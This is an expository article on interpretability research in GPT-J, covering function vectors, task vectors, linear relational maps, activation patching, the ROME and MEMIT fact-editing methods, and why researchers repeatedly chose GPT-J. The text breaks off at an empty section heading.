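# Function vectors and linear relational maps in GPT-J

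## What the studies were looking for

A function vector is a list of numbers that researchers take from inside a language model while it works through examples of a task. When they add it back in while the model processes a new input, the model often performs the same task without examples. A linear relational map is a matrix and a vector that together turn the model's internal representation of a subject, such as Miles Davis, into its prediction of a related object, such as the trumpet. Both belong to interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network do. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, August 2023) described the maps. In October 2023, two groups working independently published papers on vectors for tasks: *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Todd, Li and colleagues, and *In-Context Learning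 Creates Task Vectors*, by Hendel, Geva and Globerson. All three papers report experiments on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

### How a transformer builds a hidden state

GPT-J is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts each token off with a vector of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, and every layer adds something to it. What a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Todd and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

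$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the incoming hidden state, $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer. The multilayer perceptron is a small network that processes each token position separately. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one, so any effect the first word of a prompt has on the prediction at the end must pass through at least one attention head.

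In textbook descriptions of attention, each head produces a short vector, the layer joins these vectors end to end, and one large matrix multiplies the result. Todd and colleagues use an equivalent form. They split the large matrix into one block per head, and each block maps its head's short vector to the full width of the hidden state. This gives every head its own output in the same space as the hidden state. A researcher can average that output over many prompts, sum it with the outputs of other heads, or add it to a hidden state somewhere else. Summing heads from different layers assumes that nearby layers share a common space. For this, Todd and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changes little, and they also analyse a formulation that doesn't need the assumption.

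After the last layer, a decoder, $D$, turns the final token's hidden state into a prediction of the next token. It rescales the hidden state and compares it with a stored vector for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, or logit, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The most probable token is the model's top prediction.

The logit lens applies $D$ early, for example by decoding the hidden state after layer 12 and skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training, and on many models the middle layers already yield a sensible prediction of the next token, while the earliest often yield nonsense. But as Hernandez and colleagues point out, a hidden state may hold much more than a prediction of the next token. In "Miles Davis plays the", the hidden state at "Davis" has to help predict whatever follows a name. The logit lens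 would show mostly that prediction, even if the same vector also held his instrument, his birthplace and other facts about him.

### A task shown by examples

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:", a capable language model continues with "small", without being told to give opposites and without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning (ICL), which Atkinson and Harsha (2024) define in their course notes, *In-context Learning*, as a fall in the model's prediction error as examples of a task are added to the prompt. They date its modern study to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model that did well on a wide range of language benchmarks without further training on them.

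An ICL prompt is a series of input-output pairs followed by a query. Two stripped-down versions serve as controls in the later experiments. A zero-shot prompt holds only the query, "big:". A shuffled-label prompt keeps the examples but mixes up their answers, as in "hot: late, tall: cold, early: short, big:". Shuffling preserves the words and format but removes the task, though not always completely. A shuffled list of countries and capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital, and Todd and colleagues acknowledge that a model can guess some tasks from wrong answers.

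Since the weights do not change, whatever leads from "big" to "small" after one set of examples and to "grande" after another must sit in the hidden states. That still leaves room for very different mechanisms. Attention gives the last token access to all the examples at every layer, so the model might compare the query with each example afresh and never form anything one could call the task. Hendel and colleagues mention nearest-neighbour prediction as a possibility of this sort. Their own hypothesis is much tidier. Write $S$ for the examples, $x$ for the query and $T([S,x])$ for the model's output on the two together. They propose that

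$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The early layers compress the examples into one vector, $\mathcal{A}(S)$, which does not depend on the query, and the later layers apply that vector to the query without using the examples again. The architecture does not guarantee either step.

### A fact in three parts

The other line of work starts from facts, which artificial intelligence researchers have long written as triples of subject, relation and object. For example, (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) and (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) are two instances of the same relation. Besides encyclopedic facts like these, Hernandez and colleagues include common sense (a banana is yellow), properties of words, and stereotypes that a model has absorbed, such as the association of "doctor" with "man".

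Earlier research had found roughly where such facts are located in a transformer. As the subject's tokens pass through the first half of the layers, the multilayer perceptrons add stored facts about the subject to the hidden state, such as that Davis played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. Later, attention heads carry the fact that completes the sentence to the last position. The subject representation $s$ is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at some intermediate layer. The vector $o$ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt after the last layer, which $D$ decodes as "trumpet". It was still unclear how the model gets from $s$ to $o$, a computation that runs through many layers and is far from linear.

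### Present in the state, or used by the model

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to sort trumpeters from guitarists using a model's hidden states for their names. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but the model may not use that information when it completes "Miles Davis plays the". Hernandez and colleagues also warn that the probe may have learned to solve the problem by itself, in which case its success would lead researchers to overestimate what the network contains. They raise a similar doubt about their own maps, which might predict the model's answers well and still describe something the model never uses.

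Activation patching tests what an internal value does by replacing it with the value from another run of the model and checking whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple procedure. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one value, such as the output of the multilayer perceptron in one layer, overwritten by the saved one. The researcher compares the scores of "Paris" and "Rome", and repeats this for every layer. Where the patch shifts the prediction towards Paris, the model is processing information about which landmark it is.

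The pair of prompts determines what such a test can detect. If the saved values come from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the patch finds where the model represents the language of the text and may miss factual recall. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" isolates which attribute is requested. A positive result applies only to the difference between the two prompts, and only to prompts of the kind tested.

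The direction of copying also matters. Copying values from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the corrupted prompt into the intact one tests whether it is necessary to maintain that answer. Neither result implies the other. If an answer needs two components at once, restoring one achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted, but breaking either one loses the answer. If either component is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking one does not lose it. Real models have redundancy of this second kind. When a researcher disables some heads, backup heads compensate for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so testing heads by disabling them can make an important head look minor.

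To find function vectors, Todd and colleagues take attention head outputs from prompts that show the task and put them, one head at a time, into prompts with shuffled labels. If this restores the right answer, it is some evidence that the head carries the task. The test could miss heads that matter only in combination with others. More generally, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports, from experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Some corruptions also seem to push a model outside its normal range of behaviour, which the paper suggests may make the findings unreliable.

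### Offsets and affine maps

Both lines of work test whether something complicated inside the model has a simple mathematical form, either an offset or an affine map. An offset is a fixed vector added to any input. An affine map multiplies the input by a fixed matrix $W$ and then adds a fixed vector $b$.

Two dimensions are enough to see the difference. Let the first number say which end of a scale a word stands for and the second say which scale it is, so that "big" is (3, 2), "small" is (1, 2), "hot" is (3, 5) and "cold" is (1, 5). The offset (−2, 0) takes "big" to "small" and "hot" to "cold". Apply it to "small", however, and it gives (−1, 2), where there is no word at all. Now take the affine map

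$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map flips the sign of the first number and then adds 4. "Big" becomes (−3 + 4, 2), which is "small", and "small" becomes (−1 + 4, 2), which is "big". "Hot" and "cold" swap in the same way.

No offset $v$ can take every word to its opposite when added to it. Adding $v$ twice would have to bring each word back, so $2v = 0$ and $v$ does nothing. Todd and colleagues use this argument to separate function vectors from plain offsets between words. A function vector is also added to the hidden state, but partway up the model, so the layers above can transform the result nonlinearly.

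An affine map must send the point halfway between two subjects to the point halfway between their objects, but nothing in a transformer enforces this. Two simpler maps are special cases. If $W$ leaves its input unchanged, the map only adds the offset $b$. If $b$ is also zero, the map returns its input, and decoding that is the logit lens. Hernandez and colleagues use both as baselines, which shows whether the matrix improves the results.

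Neither form was new in 2023. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors of a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that had one fixed vector for each word, whatever the context. They found that the difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was about the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars", and that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". To answer "see is to saw as return is to what", they subtracted the vector for "see" from the vector for "saw", added the result to the vector for "return", and chose the word whose vector was closest in direction to the sum. With their best vectors, this method got 39.6 per cent of 8,000 such grammatical questions right, while guessing would have got a small fraction of one per cent.

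Representing relations as matrices is an even older idea. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, a technical report published in a journal in March 2001, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Their first example places the digits 0 to 9 on a circle, 36 degrees apart, so "plus 3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which carries 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. Ten such rotations return every digit to its starting point, which adding the same nonzero vector ten times cannot do. Trained on 70 of the 90 possible sums, their system completed all 90. On 112 family relationships, using three dimensions, it made no errors when 12 were held back during training, whereas earlier neural networks typically made one or two errors with only four held back.

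Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors and matrices to fit relations, so their model had a matrix for "aunt" by design. The later studies examined GPT-J, which learned only to predict the next token and has no component designed to represent a relation or a task.

### The two questions of 2023

Two groups tested whether a model uses a single vector to represent a task demonstrated in its prompt. Hendel and colleagues looked for that vector in a single hidden state and called it a task vector, a name they acknowledge borrowing from work on directions in a model's weights. Todd and colleagues looked for it in the outputs of a few attention heads. Both groups required that the vector not only differ between tasks but also cause the model to perform the task in a prompt that did not demonstrate it.

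Hernandez and colleagues asked a similar question about facts, namely whether one affine map reads out a relation, with the same $W$ and $b$ for Miles Davis, Carol Jantsch and every other musician. They called such a map a linear relational embedding (LRE), taking the name from Paccanaro and Hinton but adding the vector $b$. An LRE had to predict the model's answers for subjects not used to estimate it. It also had to work in reverse, so that given "guitar", it would yield a change to the representation of Miles Davis that makes the model answer "guitar".

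## Choosing the model: why GPT-J was used so often

To extract a function vector or a linear relational map, a researcher has to read and overwrite a model's hidden states, which requires the model's weights. In early 2021 that ruled out GPT-3, because OpenAI sold access through an online interface and kept the weights private. The best-known downloadable model was GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

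### The release

EleutherAI, by its own account, began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, its members argued that interpretability research needs access to the model itself, and that some abilities worth studying, such as learning from examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models. Aran Komatsuzaki proposed GPT-J and planned its design, and Ben Wang wrote the code. Their citation dates the model to May 2021, and the newsletter Import AI (2021) had linked to it by 14 June. Anyone could download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits modification and commercial use.

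EleutherAI's model card lists 6,053,381,344 parameters, 28 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Wang and Komatsuzaki trained GPT-J on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, a public 825 GiB text collection that EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books and code. Training took about five weeks on computers that Google provided for free.

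On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-J scored 69.7 per cent and GPT-2 XL scored 51.2 per cent using the same test software. OpenAI had reported 70.3 per cent for a GPT-3 of similar size and 76.2 per cent for the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In his release post, Komatsuzaki claimed that no other public model did better on tasks when the prompt contained no examples.

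### How its layers differ from GPT-3's

Komatsuzaki followed the design of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 closely, but made a few changes, mostly for speed. In GPT-3, the attention heads in a layer add their output to the hidden state first, and the multilayer perceptron then reads the result. In GPT-J the heads and the perceptron work in parallel. Both read the same incoming hidden state, and the layer adds their outputs together:

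$$\text{GPT-3:}\quad u = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = u + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(u))$$

$$\text{GPT-J:}\quad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1})) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before it enters a component. With the parallel design, chips that share a layer's work need to combine their results only once per layer in each pass through the model, rather than twice. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger EleutherAI model of almost the same design, and reports that the parallel design made training 15 per cent faster, with similar progress early in training.

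This matters a little when tracing information through GPT-J. If a head in layer 9 copies something from an example to the last token, the first perceptron that can use it is in layer 10. The layer equation that Todd and colleagues start from holds for both designs.

Also for speed, Komatsuzaki made each attention head 256 numbers wide, twice the width in a GPT-3 of similar size. GPT-J therefore has only 448 heads, while Meta's later 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,024. Todd and colleagues patch every head separately, so on the same prompts their search takes fewer than half as many runs on GPT-J as on Llama 2.

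### The alternatives

In April 2022, Black and colleagues listed only a handful of freely available models larger than GPT-2, not counting designs that use only part of the network for each token. These were EleutherAI's own models, the Chinese model PanGu-α, Facebook's FairSeq models and Megatron-11B, which they could not get to work with the published code. Meta released OPT a month later and LLaMA in early 2023. The table gives the main options up to autumn 2023. Its memory figures cover only the weights, at two bytes per parameter.

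| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory for weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | Open download |
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | 12 GB | Open download, Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 20 billion | 40 GB | Open download, Apache 2.0 |
| OPT | 2022 | 125 million to 175 billion | 13 GB for the 6.7-billion version | Research use only; largest version on request |
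| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | 13 GB for the smallest | Research use only, on application |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | 24 GB for the largest | Open download, Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | 13 GB for the smallest | Download after accepting Meta's terms |

A university group might have had one or two graphics cards such as the Nvidia A6000, which has 48 GB of memory. Black and colleagues recommended a single A6000, or a pair of smaller cards, just to run GPT-NeoX-20B. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up about 40 GB, leaving little room on an A6000 for the intermediate values needed to compute derivatives. GPT-J would leave about 36 GB free. At four bytes per parameter, which researchers often prefer for numerical work, GPT-J still needs only 24 GB, while GPT-NeoX-20B would need 80.

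GPT-J came out almost a year before OPT, and by the time LLaMA appeared, researchers had already built methods and data around GPT-J. Size alone does not explain the choice, since the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT and the smallest LLaMA are about as large.

### ROME, MEMIT and CounterFact

Much of that groundwork came from two papers on editing facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They used a form of activation patching they called causal tracing. They ran the prompt first normally, then with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model answer incorrectly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

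Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a perceptron's output at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that perceptrons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name.

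To test this, they changed the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix $W$ of a perceptron as a memory that turns a key vector $k$, which identifies the subject, into a value vector $v$, which holds facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed its key $k_*$ and searched for a value $v_*$ that made the model answer "Paris". They then replaced $W$ with

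$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

Meng and colleagues also built a dataset, CounterFact, and used it to test such edits on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It contains 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false replacement. Each record also includes a paraphrase of the prompt, prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same, and prompts for longer passages. The replacements are false so that they are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data, which means that if the model gives the new answer after an edit, the edit is probably the reason.

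GPT-J became the main model with Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, who wanted to insert thousands of facts at once. Causal tracing on GPT-J pointed to the perceptrons in layers 3 to 8, so their method, MEMIT, spreads each edit over those six layers. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes up the rest. In each layer the change to the matrix is

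$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the desired values and those the layer currently produces. $C_0$ represents the keys already in use. A larger $C_0$ makes the change smaller, which protects existing memories.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 real-world facts into GPT-J. The model answered 26.4 per cent of the prompts correctly before the edits and 96.7 per cent afterwards, or 89.7 per cent when they rephrased the prompts. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When they instead used ROME to insert the same facts one after another, that accuracy fell to 0.9 per cent.

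These results show that changing the perceptrons is enough to change the answer, but not that recall happens only in the perceptrons. Hernandez and colleagues cite later studies suggesting that retrieval is spread over many layers and attention heads. Still, by late 2022 researchers had identified GPT-J's important layers, and they had a method that worked on the model and a large set of facts to test.

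### Stated and inferred reasons

Few authors explain why they chose GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues mention hardware, but only to explain how many examples they used. They estimated each relational map from eight examples because that was the most they could fit on a single A6000 GPU with GPT-J. Each example requires a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which is 4,096 by 4,096 for GPT-J. The prompt for each example also included the other seven, so adding examples made every prompt longer and used more memory. The limit probably had little effect on their results, since for most relations these levelled off after about five examples. With the larger LLaMA-13B they used five.

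Todd and colleagues' stated criterion is that a model must be capable of in-context learning. GPT-J and the four other models they tested all meet it, so their reason for preferring GPT-J in the detailed experiments has to be inferred.

One likely reason for choosing GPT-J over GPT-2 XL is that it could recall more facts. Hernandez and colleagues tested their maps only on facts that the model already got right, so a model that recalled fewer facts gave them less to test. Of 298 companies, GPT-J could name the chief executive of about 90 and GPT-2 XL of about 15. Of 994 people, GPT-J could name the mother of about 183 and GPT-2 XL of about 84. But LLaMA-13B could name 614 of the mothers, so by 2023 recall was a reason to choose LLaMA over GPT-J. One small technical obstacle to using LLaMA was that it splits years into separate digits. Hernandez and colleagues scored only the first token of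 each answer, so they had to drop two relations about presidents and years when they tested LLaMA.

GPT-J also benefits unusually well from examples in the prompt. Black and colleagues compared average scores with no examples and with five, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-J gained 0.053, while the FairSeq model of similar size gained 0.005. GPT-NeoX-20B gained 0.060, and Black and colleagues suspected that the training data it shares with GPT-J explained the large gains. This makes GPT-J convenient for studying in-context learning, but possibly not typical. Their report also shows that results from one model may not hold for others. An earlier group tested only GPT-3 and concluded that examples didn't help on a broad test of knowledge, but GPT-NeoX-20B and the FairSeq models improved clearly with five.

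The public training data is a weaker explanation for the choice in 2023. Researchers can count how often a statement occurs in the Pile and compare the count with the model's behaviour. Black and colleagues cite a study that found GPT-J did better on arithmetic calculations that occur more often in the Pile. They could not run the same check on GPT-3 or the FairSeq models, whose developers had not released the data. A later study of relational maps also relies on such counts. But the procedures for extracting a function vector or a relational map use only prompts and the model's internal values, so they would work just as well on a model with secret training data. Pythia, which EleutherAI also trained on the Pile, offered the same advantage from April 2023.

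The best-supported explanation is that researchers carried GPT-J over from the fact-editing papers. Hernandez and colleagues took 20 of their 26 factual relations from CounterFact and read the subject's hidden state at its last token because causal tracing had identified that position as important. Todd and colleagues adapted the same kind of causal analysis to attention heads. The projects also shared researchers. Arnab Sen Sharma and David Bau worked on MEMIT, the relational maps and function vectors, and Kevin Meng and Yonatan Belinkov worked on ROME, MEMIT and the maps. A group that already has working code for a model and knows which of its layers matter has good reason to start its next project with that model.

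Researchers could use the same data with other models, however. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports experiments on Mamba-2.8b, which is not a transformer, and on a Pythia model of the same size, using both CounterFact and the relations collected by Hernandez and colleagues.

### Whether GPT-J was the default

Hernandez and colleagues report results for GPT-J unless they say otherwise. For a wider comparison, the table covers the 2023 studies of function vectors and relational maps, the two fact-editing papers that came before them, and two later papers that reused their data or settings. One of the later papers, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), proposes another editing method.

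| Paper | Models | Model in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, on ROME (2022) | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with others in an appendix | GPT-2 XL for tracing, both for editing |
| Meng and colleagues, on MEMIT (2022) | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-J |
| Hernandez and colleagues (2023) | GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-13B | GPT-J |
| Todd and colleagues (2023) | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, three sizes of Llama 2 | GPT-J for the search through heads |
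| Hendel and colleagues (2023) | Seven models, including GPT-J | LLaMA |
| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) | Mamba-2.8b, Pythia-2.8b | Mamba-2.8b |
| *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) | GPT-J, LLaMA | Both |

GPT-J is the main model in three of the seven papers, and Sen Sharma and Bau are authors of all three. Hendel and colleagues, who were outside that group, included GPT-J but featured LLaMA. Seven papers chosen for their connection to one subject cannot represent interpretability research as a whole, but they do support the narrower claim that GPT-J was the usual starting model for one connected group of researchers between 2022 and 2023, and a common second choice for others. Todd and colleagues used GPT-J both to search through heads and to test whether a function vector still works when the prompt has a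 different format or is ordinary prose. The results of those tests depend more on GPT-J than the headline accuracies do, because Todd and colleagues also report the accuracies for larger models.

Researchers kept using GPT-J after the original reasons for choosing it no longer applied. By December 2024 they could download much stronger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. *Joint Knowledge Editing* nevertheless includes GPT-J in its experiments and reuses MEMIT's 2022 settings for it, with the same six layers and the same weight of 15,000 on existing memories. LLaMA needed different layers and a different weight. Inserting 10,000 facts with MEMIT took about nine hours on GPT-J at full precision and 3.6 hours on LLaMA at half precision.

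## Extracting a vector for a task

When GPT-J reads a prompt with ten pairs of opposites followed by a new word, its hidden state at the last token has to hold whatever the model needs to produce the opposite of that word. Part of that state depends on the new word, and another part may be the same in every prompt about opposites. The two groups tried to isolate this shared part.

### The average hidden state

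The simplest way to find what many prompts have in common is to average over them, and Todd and colleagues began this way. They collected a set $P_t$ of ICL prompts for a task $t$, ran the model on each prompt $p$, and saved the hidden state at the last token after layer $\ell$. In their standard format, each example has one line with "Q:" and the input and another with "A:" and the output, so every prompt ends on the colon after which the answer should come. The layer average is

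$$\bar{h}_\ell^t = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p)$$

They then gave the model a zero-shot prompt with a new word and added the average to the hidden state at the last token, after the same layer:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \bar{h}_\ell^t$$

When the average for antonyms was added at layer 12, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time with no examples in the prompt. Across six tasks, however, the method raised average zero-shot accuracy only from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent.

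The way a transformer builds its hidden states suggests why the gain is small. Each layer only adds to the state, so the average is itself a sum:

$$\bar{h}_\ell^t = \bar{h}_0^t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Big( \bar{m}_k^t + \sum_j \bar{a}_{kj}^t \Big)$$

After twelve layers of GPT-J, the hidden state is the sum of a starting vector, 12 perceptron outputs and 192 attention head outputs. Many of these terms probably have little to do with opposites. They may encode that the current token is a colon, for example, or that a short answer should follow. The zero-shot run already contains much of the same material, so adding the average roughly doubles it. GPT-J rescales the hidden state before each layer processes it, so the part specific to the new word will then be relatively smaller. Todd and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, two obvious remedies are to overwrite the hidden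 state rather than add to it, or to add only the terms that matter.

### One state from one prompt

Hendel and colleagues used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the correct continuation is "Yellow". They took their vector from the hidden state at the final arrow and overwrote the state in another run with it. They hypothesized that the first $L$ layers turn the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta$ that the remaining layers apply to the query $x$. In an ordinary run, however, the first $L$ layers could mix the query into $\theta$, and the later layers could use the examples directly.

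To keep the query out of $\theta$, they ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query $x'$, such as "Plum", and saved the arrow's state after layer $L$. To keep the examples away from the later layers, they ran the model a second time on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state after layer $L$ with the saved one:

$$\theta = h_L([S, x', \rightarrow]), \qquad h_L([x, \rightarrow]) := \theta$$

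The layers above $L$ then ran as usual. The replacement discards any information about "Corn" at the arrow and substitutes a state computed in a prompt about plums. A correct answer therefore requires the upper layers to get "Corn" from its own position and the rule from $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but accuracy was poor.

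They chose $L$ by trying different layers on a development set. In the three LLaMA models, which have 32, 40 and 60 layers, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer. They also tested GPT-J and three sizes of Pythia. The 18 tasks included operations on letters, translation, grammar, antonyms and facts from CounterFact, all with one-token answers. In every model the task vector kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary ICL, while the query alone gave only 10 to 20 per cent.

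These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on nine of them.

| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Full prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Person to native language | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Letter to upper case | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Spanish to English | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Country to capital | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
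| Antonyms | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Last letter in a list | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| English to French | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Letter to lower case | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Every score in the last two columns is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test queries per task, so gaps of a few hundredths may be chance. The loss on lower case is far too large to be chance. All three Pythia models scored 1.00 on the same task with a task vector, so a single state can carry the rule, but GPT-J's did so poorly. GPT-J also got 43 per cent of antonyms right from the bare query and an arrow, which makes the antonym row less impressive.

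The procedure shows that the upper layers can work without the examples, but not whether they do so in an ordinary run, when the examples are still available. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and overwrote the arrow's state with the vector for another task that takes the same kind of input. Accuracy on the vector's task was 0.77 with examples of "next letter" and a vector for "upper case", 0.78 with examples of picking the last item in a list and a vector for picking the first, and 0.95 with examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form. Without the injected vector, the same prompts gave accuracies of 0.92 to 0.96 on the tasks in their examples.

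The model mostly performs the injected task, but the comparison favors that task because overwriting the state also removes whatever the lower layers had gathered there about the demonstrated task. The result does show that the upper layers seldom recover the demonstrated task from the examples. They might still use the examples in smaller ways when nothing contradicts them.

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should also change little when the examples or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors per task on LLaMA 7B, with different examples and dummy queries each time. In a two-dimensional t-SNE projection, each task formed its own cluster, and related tasks lay near each other. But t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together and can make groups look more separate than they are. The distances between vectors are better evidence, since they were smaller within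 a task than between tasks. The type of input alone cannot explain the clusters, since "next letter" and "upper case" both start from a lower-case letter but formed separate clusters.

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that harder ones may need more than one vector. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina later found evidence for this in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, which tested vectors of this kind on 3,096 tasks with Llama-3-8B. Accuracy again peaked at an intermediate layer, such as the 15th, but varied widely by task type. Complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

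### A sum of attention heads

Todd and colleagues kept the addition but selected which terms to add. Their function vector is the sum of the average outputs of ten attention heads. Extracting it takes four steps, all of which use values at the last token of the prompt.

They begin by averaging each head separately. For each task they run the model on 100 clean prompts, each with ten correct examples and a query, and compute the mean output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$:

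$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^t = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

One run per prompt gives the outputs of all 448 heads in GPT-J, each a vector of 4,096 numbers.

Next they measure what each head contributes to the answer. They write 25 shuffled-label prompts per task. For a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ whose query has the correct answer $y$, they record the probability $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ that the model assigns to $y$. They then run the same prompt again, overwriting the output of one head with its mean from the clean prompts. The change in probability is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

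$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

The term "indirect" comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect into the parts that pass through different intermediate steps. Here the cause is the correct pairing of inputs and outputs, and the indirect effect is the part of its effect on the answer that passes through one head.

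The third step averages these effects, first over the 25 shuffled prompts of a task and then, for GPT-J, over 18 tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{18} \sum_{t=1}^{18} \Big( \frac{1}{25} \sum_{i=1}^{25} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,i}) \Big)$$

Here $\tilde{p}_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$. In all 18 tasks the model must produce an answer that does not appear in the prompt, and with ten examples GPT-J does better than always giving the most common answer. Patching 448 heads in 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks takes 201,600 runs.

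Finally, they rank the heads by average indirect effect (AIE), take the top ten as the set $\mathcal{A}$, and sum their mean outputs for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^t$$

The ten heads are the same for every task, but their mean outputs differ, so antonyms and capitals get different vectors. Todd and colleagues add the vector to the last token's hidden state, $h_\ell' = h_\ell + v_t$, usually at layer 9 of GPT-J. With zero-shot prompts on the six tasks, the function vector reached 57.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 9.5 per cent for the layer average.

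Todd and colleagues compared the function vector only with their own layer average, so this result does not show that it is six times as good as the task vector of Hendel and colleagues. Like the layer average, the task vector comes from a whole hidden state, but Hendel and colleagues took it from a single prompt, overwrote the state instead of adding to it, tuned the layer, and tested on other tasks.

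### One head with invented numbers

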